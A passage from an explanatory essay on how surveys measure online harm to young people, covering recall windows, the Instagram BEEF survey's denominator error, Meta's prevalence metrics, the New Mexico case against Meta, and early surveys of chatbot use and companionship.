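A disadvantage of a landmark is that the recall window gets longer as fieldwork goes on, so students who answer in June have more months to report than students who answer in February.

### Turning a weekly figure into a yearly one

Even if respondents remembered perfectly, researchers could not convert a rate from one recall window to another without more information. If 1% of people are affected in any given week, the yearly rate depends on how often the same people are affected again.

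| Who is affected | Share affected at least once in 52 weeks | Average weeks affected, among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| The same 1% every week | 1% | 52 |
| A vulnerable tenth of the population, each with a 10% chance every week | 10% | 5.2 |
| Everyone has an independent 1% chance every week | 41% | 1.3 |
| A different 1% every week | 52% | 1 |

The 41% figure assumes that the weeks are independent. A person then has a 99% chance of being unaffected in any given week, so the chance of being unaffected in all 52 is 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.59, and 1 − 0.59 = 0.41. The yearly figure could be as high as 52 × 1% = 52% if nobody is affected twice.

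All four rows have the same average, 0.52 affected weeks per person per year, but they differ in how many people those weeks are spread across. The yearly rate equals 52 times the weekly rate, divided by the average number of affected weeks among people affected at least once that year. If that average is four weeks, a weekly rate of 1% becomes a yearly rate of 13%.

Asking only people who were abused last week how often it has happened this year will usually overestimate the average. Suppose one pupil is abused every week and another in only one week of the year. A survey about last week will always count the first pupil but has a one in 52 chance of counting the second, so its "yes" answers come mainly from people who are abused often. Researchers need to ask everyone about the whole year or, better, ask the same people the same short question several times.

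The Cyberbullying Research Center's figures show how unrealistic it can be to treat each month as independent. If every student had an independent 33% chance of being cyberbullied each month, about 70% would have been affected after three months and 99% after a year. Yet only 58% of the students said they had *ever* experienced cyberbullying. Forgetting may explain some of the shortfall, but most of it is probably due to the same students being affected repeatedly.

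An Australian survey suggests something similar. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, asked 3,454 children aged 10 to 17 about things others had done online to humiliate them or make them feel bad. Seven per cent said someone had at some point made a fake online identity or profile of them without permission, and 4% said it had happened in the past 12 months. If a different 4% were affected each year, the total would reach 7% in less than two years, and most of the children had probably been online for longer. Some children may have been affected in more than one year. Others may have forgotten an early case or misremembered it as happening in the past year. The risk could also be higher for teenagers than for younger children. A single survey with two recall windows can't separate these possibilities.

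### What a repeated series can show

A survey with a flawed question can still detect change, as long as the flaws stay the same. Suppose a question always misses half of the victims and never counts non-victims. If the true rate rises from 16% to 20%, the measured rate rises from 8% to 10%. Both measured rates are too low, but the relative increase of 25% is correct.

The YRBS is the steadiest of the American series. In CDC's *Youth Risk Behavior Survey Data Summary & Trends Report*, the share of students reporting electronic bullying is 15% or 16% in every round from 2013 to 2023. In 2017, CDC kept the core question but replaced its examples of email and chatrooms with texting, Instagram and Facebook. Keeping the old examples would have preserved the wording but made the question less relevant to what students were doing. The stable rate suggests the replacement didn't cause a large jump,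 though the new wording could have hidden a small change in either direction.

Bright Defense's *Cyberbullying Statistics* shows that in the Cyberbullying Research Center's series, by contrast, the lifetime rate rose from 33.6% to 58.2% between 2016 and 2025, and the 30-day rate from 16.5% to 32.7%. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the increase as continuing. The two series cover somewhat different years, but this can't fully explain the disagreement, because the center's lifetime rate had already reached about 55% by 2023.

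Milder incidents may have become more common while bullying that fits the YRBS definition did not. Teenagers may also have become more willing to call an incident "cyberbullying", which would affect the YRBS less if its definition limits what they count. The split-form experiments give some reason to doubt that it does, because definitions often had little effect on the answers. A change in who joined the center's online samples could also have raised the rate, even if the questions stayed the same. The YRBS is better evidence on the national trend because it has consistently recruited through random samples of schools, but it doesn't rule out growth in the milder incidents that its definition excludes.

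The School Crime Supplement shows a smaller rise, which is exaggerated by the usual practice of reporting it as a share of bullied students. NCES's *New Data Show Growth in Online Bullying* (2019) reported that 15% of bullied students in 2016–17 were bullied online or by text. By 2021–22 that share had reached 22%. Among all students, the rate went from about 3% to about 4%. The online share also grows when other bullying falls, and the overall rate of bullying in the supplement fell from 28% in 2010–11 to 19% in 2021–22.

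NCES has also had to change its questions. In 2018–19 it ran a split-form experiment on two versions of an updated series, and 22% of students reported bullying on the first version, according to Education Research Report's *Updates on Student Reports of Bullying 2018-19* (2022). Running two versions in the same year is a good way to keep results comparable over time when the wording changes. If, for example, the old wording gives 20% and the new wording gives 23% among randomly assigned students, researchers can attribute about three points of any later jump to the questionnaire.

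The rules for counting answers also need to stay fixed. For 2021–22, NCES counted bullying as repeated if it happened more than once in a day or if the student expected it to happen again. It counted a power imbalance if several students had acted as a team. Applying a stricter rule to the same answers would make bullying appear to fall.

Many published trends lack this consistency. The EU review reports that the rate in Poland rose from 7% in 2010 to 31.5% in 2018, based on two versions of the EU Kids Online survey. The first covered children aged 9 to 16 and the second those aged 11 to 17, so some of the increase came from leaving out the youngest children. That change can't explain a fourfold rise, but the revised questionnaire might explain much of it. In Spain, the reported rise from 5% to 12% compares two different surveys.

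The pandemic produced more comparisons of this kind. Sorrentino and colleagues reviewed 16 studies and found increases in many Asian countries and Australia but decreases in Western countries. However, the Australian researchers used one questionnaire from 2015 to 2019 and a different one in 2020. Two South Korean studies collected answers in person through teachers in 2019 and online in 2020. Pupils may report things online that they would not write down with a teacher in the room, so the South Korean increases may partly reflect greater candour.

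Even when a survey's wording stays the same, comparing two rounds can be misleading if one of them was unusual. The YRBS rate of bullying at school rose from 15% in 2021 to 19% in 2023, but most of that rise was probably a return to normal. The rate had been about 20% in 2019, and the 12-month window for the 2021 survey included months when many students were learning at home and had less opportunity to be bullied on school property.

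CDC asked the electronic bullying question again in 2025, and its *2025 and 2027 National Youth Risk Behavior Survey* includes plans for a table of results for both years. CDC's main report on the 2025 round, *Youth Health in Focus* (2026), focuses on diet, exercise, sleep, digital behaviour and mental health. Education Week's *CDC's Latest Youth Behavior Report Offers a Narrower Look at Teen Health* notes that the report largely omits violence, although CDC's online data still include many of the omitted measures. Researchers extending the series should use those data and check each round's questionnaire before treating a change of one or two percentage points as a trend.

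## Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Researchers outside the companies concerned ran all the surveys described so far. In 2021 Instagram surveyed a very large sample of its own users about bad experiences in the past seven days. For the best-known result, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Instagram's owner, Meta, received a figure nearly twice the correct one because it used the wrong base.

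### The company's two measures

Meta tracks problems on its platforms in two ways. One is content prevalence, the share of content views that went to material breaking Meta's rules. Meta estimates it by labelling samples of content for violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). The estimate depends on how well the labelling works. Measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose that quarter because Meta had improved its training for labelling, so the rise doesn't show that users saw more violence.

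Content prevalence also depends on the platform's rules. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would allow more speech, and in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) it described prevalence as largely unchanged for most problem areas. But when a company relaxes a rule, posts that only the old rule forbade no longer count toward prevalence. A steady figure after such a change is therefore weak evidence that users' experience stayed the same. Meta now publishes these figures twice a year, starting with *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

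Meta also surveyed users. Its long-running Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS) covered problems such as nudity, bullying, hate speech and fake accounts. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as nudity, whereas content prevalence relies on the company's definition. An internal guide to TRIPS is among the *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* that Arturo Béjar, a former consultant to Instagram, later made available.

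For each experience, TRIPS respondents could say that it had happened in the last 7 days, that it had happened longer ago, or that it had not happened. Meta counted only the first answer in the rate it reported. The researchers included the second to reduce over-reporting. Suppose a user got a threatening message three weeks ago. If the survey asks only about the last week, the honest answer is "no", but that feels like saying that nothing happened, so some people will answer "yes" to report the message. The middle option lets them report it accurately. It does less to prevent telescoping, in which respondents sincerely misremember an older event as having happened in the last week.

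The survey also separated experience from hearsay. It measured "perceived reach", the share of people who had seen or experienced a problem themselves, and "reputational reach", the share who had heard about it from friends or in the news. If a survey asks only about the first, some respondents will report problems they have only heard about. This is most likely with dangers that get a lot of news coverage, as chatbot harms now do.

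### What the 2021 survey asked

Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, which developed the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). TRIPS concentrated on experiences that broke the rules, and the team wanted BEEF to cover whatever else made people unhappy on Instagram. The researchers' slides (Instagram, 2024) on the resulting survey became public as a court exhibit.

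The survey had 22 questions, all with the TRIPS answer options. Some asked about serious matters, such as unwanted sexual advances or seeing people harm themselves. Others asked whether the user had seen too many ads, had trouble posting a picture, or felt that not enough people saw what they shared. One asked about the app freezing or crashing.

Instagram surveyed a random sample of users worldwide between 27 June and 8 July 2021. The Record misprints the sample size, which was probably meant to be 238,000, and Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* gives it as 270,000. Each person got five of the 22 questions, chosen at random, so a typical question had perhaps 50,000 to 60,000 answers.

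The researchers wanted so many respondents partly because of an experiment. Instagram had withheld recent changes to the app from one group of users, and the researchers wanted to detect a difference as small as one percentage point between that group and everyone else. Users with the changes reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting, but more worry about their data. Vague wording does little harm to this kind of comparison because both groups answered the same questions.

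Only people who reported at least one of their five issues in the past week got follow-up questions, which were about one reported issue picked at random. These covered how often it had happened, where in the app it happened, what emotions it caused and how long they lasted, and what the person did about it.

The survey asked users "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" without defining "unwanted sexual advances". Later summaries described the results of another question as the share of users who were "the target of bullying", but that question never used the word "bullying". It asked whether anyone had insulted or disrespected the user, contacted them inappropriately, damaged their reputation, threatened them or left them out, and a single insult in the past week was enough to count.

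### How 24.4% became 13%

On 5 October 2021 Béjar emailed Zuckerberg and other executives. He wrote that among users aged 13 to 15, 24.4% had received unwanted advances in the last seven days, 21.8% had been the target of bullying, and 39.4% had experienced "negative comparison", meaning that other people's posts made them feel worse about themselves. Instagram's researchers had given him these figures. They later revised the figure for unwanted advances to 13%. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Béjar, 2023), submitted to a Senate subcommittee, gives the revised figure.

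The original percentages used the wrong base. Béjar explains in his notes to the internal documents that the columns for each age group covered only users who had reported a bad experience in the past week. Readers would naturally have assumed they covered all users of that age.

Correcting this requires one more number from the slides, the 54.1% of users aged 13 to 15 who reported at least one issue. If 1,000 of these users were all asked about unwanted advances, about 541 would report at least one issue, and 24.4% of those 541, or 132 people, would report unwanted advances. The other 459 add nothing to the total, because anyone who had received an advance that week would already be among the 541. The rate among all users aged 13 to 15 is therefore 13.2%.

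The same multiplication gives approximate corrections for the other two figures.

| Experience in the past 7 days, ages 13 to 15 | Share of those with any issue | Share of all users that age |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted advances | 24.4% | 13.2% |
| Target of bullying | 21.8% | 11.8% |
| Negative comparison | 39.4% | 21.3% |

The slides' rates by gender also support the corrected figures. The bullying rates in this age group are 14.4% for boys and 8.6% for girls. The corrected overall rate of 11.8% falls between these, while the original 21.8% is higher than both. For negative comparison, the rates are 14.6% for boys and 27.4% for girls, and again only the corrected figure falls between them. Instagram did not know the gender of about a quarter of the whole sample, but those users would need implausibly high rates for the original figures to be correct.

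Béjar's account of the error differs from the slides on one detail. He writes that only people with a bad experience gave their age, but according to the slides, people with no issue gave theirs too. They must have, because otherwise everyone whose age was known would have had an issue, and the 54.1% could not exist. The researchers therefore had the data for a correct table, and somebody probably chose the wrong denominator.

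The 13% is still approximate. The 54.1% covers everyone in the age group, whichever five questions they got, and the share could differ slightly among those asked about advances. Instagram also knew the age of only 67.5% of respondents, because the rest gave up before the end. People with an issue had more questions to answer before the one about age. If they gave up more often than others, both the 54.1% and the 13% are too low.

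Both figures describe the same teenagers, but as a share of different groups. Quoting them as a range, "13% to 24%", would wrongly suggest that the truth might lie anywhere between them. The 24.4% applies only to users who had a bad experience on Instagram that week, just as "one in three" applied only to the pupils in the invented class who had received hurtful messages.

Béjar told the senators that the monthly figure was obviously higher still, but the survey doesn't show how much higher, if at all. The figure for four weeks could be anywhere from the weekly figure of 13%, if the same teenagers receive advances every week, to 52%, if different teenagers do each week.

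In the interview with Tansa, Béjar asked how we could live in a world where "one in eight kids gets sexually harassed" in a week. One in eight is a fair rounding of 13%. But Béjar applied a figure for Instagram users aged 13 to 15 to all "kids", and he described unwanted advances, which were not defined, as harassment. The description of the "one in five" figure for online solicitation changed in much the same way.

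### The reporting funnel

Béjar also wrote in his email that 51% of Instagram users had had "a bad or harmful experience" in the previous week, that 1% of those users reported it, and that 2% of the reports led Instagram to remove the content. He gave the end result as 0.02%.

The 0.02% figure is correct as a share of people who had a bad experience (2% of 1%), but the share of all users is about half that. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 have a bad experience, 51 report it, and about one, or 0.01%, gets the content removed.

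The first step is the weakest. The 51% comes from all 22 questions, so it includes people who were annoyed by ads or whose app crashed, and who had no offending post to report. In his Senate testimony, Béjar nevertheless described the 1% as the share who "reported the offending content". If few people with nothing reportable filed reports, the rate among those who had received something reportable, such as a threat, must be higher than 1%, but how much higher can't be calculated from the email.

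The 51% also understates how many people had any of the 22 experiences, because each respondent answered only five questions. If all 22 were equally common and occurred independently, a rate of 51.6% on five questions would imply about 96% on the full set. Bad experiences cluster in the same people, so the real figure would be lower than 96%. The 51% is a poor summary of harm because it depends heavily on how many questions each person gets and counts a frozen screen the same as a threat.

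When Instagram asked what users had done about an issue, the most common answer was blocking or muting the account, followed by closing the app, so a low reporting rate doesn't mean that people did nothing. Some of these users may have seen no point in reporting, and others may have solved the problem without it.

### Why the surveys and content prevalence disagree

Béjar says the two measures differ because Meta's rules miss most of what hurts people. In his email, he describes how his 16-year-old daughter posted about cars on Instagram and someone commented, "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her deeply, but it was far from breaking any rule, so it would add nothing to content prevalence. Fortune (2023) adds that even vulgar sexual messages to children don't necessarily break Instagram's rules.

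Béjar also had figures from his first period at the company. Well over 90% of the issues that people reported did not technically violate policy. In half of the experiences that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to his team. 90% of people whose posts had been reported said they had not meant to upset anyone. If they were telling the truth, most of these cases would not count as bullying under Olweus's criterion of intent. These figures are from 2015 or earlier and describe people who used Facebook's reporting tools, who may differ from those who never report anything.

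Meta objected that the survey had not defined unwanted advances, and the wording of the question supports this objection. A respondent could have counted a clumsy compliment, a demand for nude photographs or an automated message from a fake account advertising sex. Across all ages, 93.8% of people who reported an advance said it came from someone they didn't know, which is as consistent with spam as with predatory adults. Instagram also had the question translated for a worldwide sample, and the translations of "advances" may have broader meanings in some languages than in others.

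In the 2005 New Hampshire survey, 13% of young American internet users reported a sexual solicitation in the past year. Instagram's survey found the same percentage in a week. The New Hampshire researchers asked follow-up questions and dropped answers that didn't meet their definition, and Instagram did not, which could explain some of the difference. But the surveys also covered different decades, countries and ages, and teenagers on Instagram are much easier for strangers to reach than most were in 2005, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the definition.

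Still, the missing definition is a reason to doubt the level of the figure more than to dismiss it, because only the recipient knows whether an advance was unwanted. The 13% doesn't measure how serious the advances were. The slides contain a hint about their effects, as unwanted advances were among the issues least likely to discourage people from posting. But that is a narrow measure of harm, since someone can be frightened by a message and go on posting as usual.

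Neither side mentioned a further reason for the gap, which is that content prevalence is a share of views, while the surveys give a share of people. Suppose that 0.05% of views are of posts that break the rules, and that each user views 1,000 posts a week. If those posts are spread at random, a user has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one in a week. The company's figure of 0.05% and a survey figure of 39% could then both be accurate, even if everyone agreed on what broke the rules.

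Private messages probably widen the gap, because a company that avoids reading them will have trouble labelling their contents. Among users who had received an unwanted advance in the past week, 68.6% said it had come in a direct message or chat.

In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denies that there is "some sort of conflict" between user surveys and prevalence metrics, and says that Meta acts on both. He is right that the two can coexist. But Béjar and a colleague say in the same article that managers who had built careers on improving the prevalence figures were unreceptive to the suggestion that this approach wasn't working. A team with a target for content prevalence can meet it without reducing the number of comments like the one Béjar's daughter received.

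The main factual question is how much of what people report as harassment breaks the rules. Béjar wrote in his email that Meta didn't know, and suggested that the share might be in single digits. To find out, researchers could ask respondents to point to the message or post they had in mind, then have reviewers label it. The TRIPS team had listed a similar goal, tying answers to specific pieces of content. Researchers could do something similar with logs of chatbot conversations.

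### The figures in court

Parts of the survey came up again in February 2026, when a deposition that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had given in March 2025 became public in a federal lawsuit in California. Rozen's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* says that about 19% of users aged 13 to 15 had reported unwanted nude images, and about 8% had "seen someone harm themselves or threaten to do so on Instagram". That phrase nearly matches a BEEF question, and Stone dated the survey to 2021, so the figures almost certainly come from BEEF.

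Mosseri testified that Meta does not generally share survey results and that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". Research on bullying partly supports him, since the same pupils can produce very different rates depending on how researchers ask and count. A company can also reasonably use a survey to track changes while doubting its absolute level. But these problems are a weak reason not to publish, because outsiders can allow for a loose question or a narrow base if they can see the wording and the denominator as well as the headline percentage.

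That same month a jury in Santa Fe began hearing a case that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had brought against Meta. On 24 March the jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $375 million.

The judge had told the jurors to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platform because they were not properly informed of its alleged risks, or would not have used it if they had been. Their answer of 75,000 is therefore not a count of harmed children, and it could include teenagers who had never received a cruel message. It is equivalent to nearly four in ten of Instagram's monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state, who numbered about 195,000 in March 2024.

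After a second phase, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, a legal term for unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. His *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment. It also required Meta to provide an easy way to report unwanted sexual advances, which Béjar had told the Senate in 2023 was missing.

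Biedscheid found that Meta's published prevalence reports did not adequately inform the public about risks to young users. He relied partly on Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, who testified that the reports measure Meta's compliance with its own ability to detect problems, not how common the problems are. The reports were also hard to find from Meta's home page or inside its apps. The judgment doesn't mention BEEF or TRIPS, although Béjar testified at the trial.

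The judge gave more weight to estimates based on a state survey of school pupils. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, combined the survey with published research and estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. He also expressed the same group as 21% of the children who had at least one mental health concern, which implies that nearly half of the age group had one. Quoting the 21% as a share of all children would double the estimate, much as the first BEEF figures did.

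Ward's figures are also claims about cause. He adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey, but unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use social media more. An expert for Meta criticised the analysis, and others argued that research had not definitively shown that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid found Ward's work reasonable and more thorough than the criticism. As a judge, he had to decide on the balance of the evidence before him, so his finding doesn't settle the scientific question.

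To show that Meta's products harmed a significant number of people, Biedscheid cited an estimate by Jennifer O'Brien, an expert on child sexual abuse. She had testified that 70,784 children in New Mexico experienced "technology-facilitated sexual abuse" in 2023. Her estimate is close to the jury's 75,000, but the two numbers are unrelated.

O'Brien's estimate covers abuse through technology in general, and Biedscheid did not state in the judgment what share involved Instagram or Facebook. He also accepted testimony that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a child's intimate images. He did not define the abuse counted in the 70,784 or explain how O'Brien had calculated it. Such an exact total probably came from multiplying a survey rate by the number of children in the state. If so, an error of one percentage point in the rate would change the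 total by thousands, so its last few digits are not meaningful.

This may not have mattered much for the judge's purpose, because a public nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people, and a far smaller estimate would have met that test. He calculated the size of the fund separately, from the projected cost of prevention and treatment programmes, which he reduced to cover five years and to reflect Meta's share of the market. But the 70,784 figure now appears in a court's findings under a heading about harm caused by Meta's products, where readers could easily mistake it for a count of children abused on Meta's platforms.

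## The first surveys of chatbot use and harm

Most early surveys about chatbots asked only whether people use them and what for, whereas Instagram asked its users about bad experiences in the past week. Journalists and legislators have still quoted the chatbot survey results in discussions of harm, often without giving the wording of the question.

Four American surveys supplied most of the figures:

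- Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February 2026, using a probability sample.
- McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025. Most of the team work at RAND, a research institute, and they used two panels that recruit at random.
- Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 that spring for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for young people. A probability panel supplied 719 of them and an opt-in panel the other 341.
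- Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, reported answers from 1,030 high-school students for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. CDT ran the previous round, CDT's *Out of Step* (2025), online.

| Survey | Question | Recall window | Base | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | "Do you ever use" an AI chatbot? | None | All adults | 49% | Use |
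| Gottfried and colleagues | Do you ever use one "for emotional support or advice"? | None | Chatbot users | 20% (10% of adults) | Use |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Do you ever use one "for companionship"? | None | Chatbot users | 8% (4% of adults) | Use |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Does using chatbots help or hurt "your relationships with other people"? | None | Chatbot users | 15% "hurts" (7% of adults) | Users' judgement of an effect |
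| McBain and colleagues | Have you sought "advice or help" from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous? | Ever | Everyone aged 12 to 21 | 13.1% | Use |
| Robb and Mann | "How often do you interact with AI companions?" | None | Everyone aged 13 to 17 | 72% at least once | Use |
| Robb and Mann | Have you ever "felt uncomfortable" with something a companion said or did? | Ever | Companion users | 34% | Discomfort |
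| Laird and colleagues | Have you or a friend talked with AI "to have a romantic relationship"? | One school year | All students | 19% | Use by the student or a friend |
| Laird and colleagues | Has personal chatbot use hurt your studies, or those of someone you know? | One school year | All students | 16% | Harm to the student or an acquaintance |

### Pew's changed question

Pew reported that chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but the two surveys asked different questions. In 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, but only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and it counted the 28% who had heard nothing as non-users. In 2026 it asked everyone "Do you ever use" one.

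These two changes affect the rate in opposite directions. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back would say "yes" to the old question and probably "no" to the new one, so the new wording lowers the rate. Dropping the filter can only raise it, because people who say they have heard nothing about chatbots are now also asked whether they use one.

The filter can't explain much of the rise from 33% to 49%. For it to explain the whole rise, well over half of the people who had heard nothing about chatbots in 2024 would have had to be using them. Chatbot use therefore grew, possibly by more than 16 points. If one in ten of the people who had ever used a chatbot had stopped by 2026, the old wording would have produced about 54%.

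Gottfried and colleagues disclose the change beside the figures and mark it on their chart of ChatGPT use, which rose from 34% in 2025 to 44% in 2026 after a similar rewording. Pew could have measured the effect of the wording with a split-form experiment, giving the old question to one random half of its sample and the new question to the other. This would have detected any effect larger than about three points. Pew had already divided its sample into random halves to ask one about Claude, Copilot and Character.ai and the other about Gemini, Meta AI and Grok.

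### "One in eight" young people

McBain and colleagues report that 13.1% of young people have used generative AI for "mental health advice", but their survey question used plainer words so that a 12-year-old could understand it. A girl who asks ChatGPT what to say to a friend after a quarrel could truthfully answer "yes", and so could a young man with severe depression who talks to it every night. The figure measures only use. Of these users, 92.7% said the advice was somewhat or very helpful, but that doesn't show the advice was good, since people may also like a chatbot that flatters them.

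The "one in eight" figure also combines very different rates by age. Among people aged 18 to 21 the rate was 22.2%, but only 147 respondents were that old. The researchers weighted them up to 37% of the sample to match the population, so they account for about 8.2 of the 13.1 percentage points (0.37 × 22.2). Nearly two-thirds of the estimate therefore depends on roughly 33 people who said "yes". The other 4.9 points come from those aged 12 to 17, who make up 63% of the population surveyed, so their rate was about 8%, or one in thirteen.

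The researchers calculated that the 13.1% represents 5.4 million people. Even if each age group were a simple random sample, the estimate could range from about 4.3 million to 6.5 million because of chance error alone.

The team's second survey, in November 2025, found a rate of 19.2%. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an increase of almost half from a year earlier, though the first survey's fieldwork took place only about nine months before. The paper acknowledges "slightly different wording". The new question added "stressed" to the list of feelings, which could include many pupils worried about upcoming exams. It also asked about "AI chatbots" instead of "generative AI" and added Character.AI and Meta AI as examples. The respondents came from one panel instead of two.

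The share of children aged 12 to 14, who use chatbots this way least, also fell from 30% of the weighted sample to 20%. Reweighting the second survey to the first survey's age mix lowers its rate by about one point, so the change in age mix explains roughly one of the six points of increase.

The answers on frequency cast more doubt on the size of the change. In the first survey 65.5% of these users sought such advice at least monthly, and in the second 42.8% did, which is 8.6% and 8.2% of all young people. Regular use had not grown, and the whole increase was among people who sought advice less than once a month. They may have been newcomers trying it out, or people counted only because the question was broader. The share of people who have ever done something also tends to rise even when habits are stable, because some people do it for the first time each month and those who did it earlier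 still count.

### What counts as a companion

Robb and Mann gave teenagers a definition of "AI companions" before asking about them. It covered digital friends or characters, such as those on Character.AI and Replika, and could include ChatGPT or Claude when used as a companion, but it excluded homework helpers. However, one of its examples of companion use was chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind", which also describes a lot of ordinary conversation with ChatGPT.

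Some respondents seem to have read the definition loosely. McBain and colleagues cite a Pew survey, published in December 2025, in which 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had ever used an AI chatbot of any kind. Companions are a type of chatbot, so fewer teenagers should have used a companion than a chatbot. But Robb and Mann found that 72% had used a companion, and the gap is wider than their margin of error of 4.2 points. The samples may differ, but some teenagers probably counted things as "companions" that Pew's respondents did not think of as chatbots, or counted using a chatbot for homework help. Robb and Mann warn that counting homework help may have inflated their figures.

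A follow-up question better measures companionship in the usual sense. Only 33% of all the teenagers chose any of the social uses listed, which were conversation practice, emotional support, role-play, friendship and romance. A larger share, 46%, described companions as "a tool or program". Since 72% had used a "companion", at least 39% had used one but reported no social use, which is more than half of all users. The true share could be higher because the question asked how teenagers "use or view" companions, so some of the 33% may never have used one.

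Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), called this use "mainstream teen behavior". Michigan Public's headline, *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025), went further, but only 8% of teenagers in the survey reported romantic or flirtatious interactions. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) was more careful and noted that the survey's definition of AI companions included ChatGPT and Claude.

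*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for the state's legislators, makes a good argument for a broad definition. It cites a British survey in which teenagers' preferred companion was ChatGPT, and Pew's finding that only 9% of American teenagers use Character.AI. A survey limited to products sold as companions would miss most use of chatbots for companionship. Pew's questions for adults avoid this problem by asking about the purpose of use, whatever the product. The results for adults and teenagers can't be compared directly, but respondents are much less likely to confuse "for companionship" with homework help.

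### "You or a friend"

The 19% from CDT's survey is the best-known figure on romance with chatbots. Laird and colleagues counted students if they "or a friend of theirs" had used AI this way, so a single case can produce many "yes" answers. If a boy has a chatbot girlfriend and ten of his friends at school know about it, eleven students can truthfully say "yes".

The inflation depends on how many friends each student can answer for. Suppose that a share *p* of students have had such a relationship, that each student knows about *k* friends, and that cases are spread at random. The share who say "yes" is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k* + 1). Working backwards from the published figures gives these values of *p*:

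| Friends each student can answer for | Romantic relationship (19% "yes") | Friend or companion (42% "yes") |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 42% |
| 1 | 10% | 24% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 9% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 5% |

Real friendships don't fit these assumptions. Students who talk to chatbots probably have friends who do so too, and many keep quiet about it. In the second RAND survey, 63% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. Both make the true rate for a given number of friends higher than the table suggests. Rumours and jokes would make it lower. Robb and Mann's 8% for romantic or flirtatious use falls inside the range, but the survey can't show where in the range the true rate lies.

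The wording loosened as CDT publicised the result. Its newsletter kept "they or a friend", but its press release had "they or someone they know", which covers many more people. NPR's story used the second version. The local station KUNR ran it under a headline that begins *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025). That part alone misstates the statistic, because the headline doesn't mention students who merely know such a person until its second half.

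A survey of professionals can have the same problem. JCOTS quotes an American Psychological Association survey in which 39% of psychologists had patients who used AI to diagnose themselves. If each psychologist saw 50 patients and 1% of all patients did this, about 39% of psychologists would have at least one such patient (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39).

Laird and colleagues also report that 32% of students who said their school used AI for many purposes said that they or a friend had had an AI romance, against 9% of students who said their school used it for few or none. This is weak evidence that AI in the classroom leads to AI relationships, because the same students reported both the school uses and the romances by ticking lists. A student who ticks boxes freely, or who notices AI more than others do, will report more school uses and more romances among friends.

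### From use to harm

Laird and colleagues list "troubling interactions between students and technology" among the risks of AI in schools. As evidence, they give the shares of students who reported that they or a friend had used AI for mental health support, as a companion, to escape from real life or for romance. Some of these conversations may have gone badly, but the question did not cover how they went. The 42% for mental health support would include a student who asked for a breathing exercise before an exam.

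Robb and Mann count social use, which 33% reported, among risks that "warrant immediate attention", though they concede that not all such use is harmful. The most common social use was conversation practice, at 18%. Some of that practice seems to have helped, since 39% of companion users said they had applied skills from it in real life.

Robb and Mann's question about discomfort comes closer to measuring harm. They found that 34% of users had ever felt uncomfortable. Most of this group said it had happened once or twice, while 6% of all users said it happened frequently. The threshold is about as low as "bothered" in the EU Kids Online survey, so it would include both a sexual message to a 13-year-old and a character that sounded a little too human. Robb and Mann point out that the survey can also undercount, because teenagers may not recognise inappropriate content or may not want to report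 it.

The 34% is a share of companion users, or about 24% of all teenagers. Robb and Mann label the bases clearly under their charts but leave some of them out of their discussion. There they mention the 33% of teenagers who use companions socially alongside "the 33% who have chosen AI over humans for serious conversations", but the second figure is a share of users, or about 24% of all teenagers. The same passage gives 24% for sharing personal information without saying that this is also a share of users, or about 17% of all teenagers.

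Researchers in one survey asked every teenager how conversations with AI companions compared with conversations with real friends, and reported that 31% found the AI conversations at least as satisfying. This base was too wide, because 28% of the sample had never used a companion and could only guess.

Of the questions for adults, Pew's question on whether chatbots help or hurt the user's own life comes closest to measuring self-reported harm. Gottfried and colleagues publish the results for both bases.

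| Effect of chatbots on the user's own... | Helps, share of users | Hurts, share of users | Hurts, share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 13% | 15% | 7% |
| Happiness | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| Creativity | 43% | 22% | 11% |

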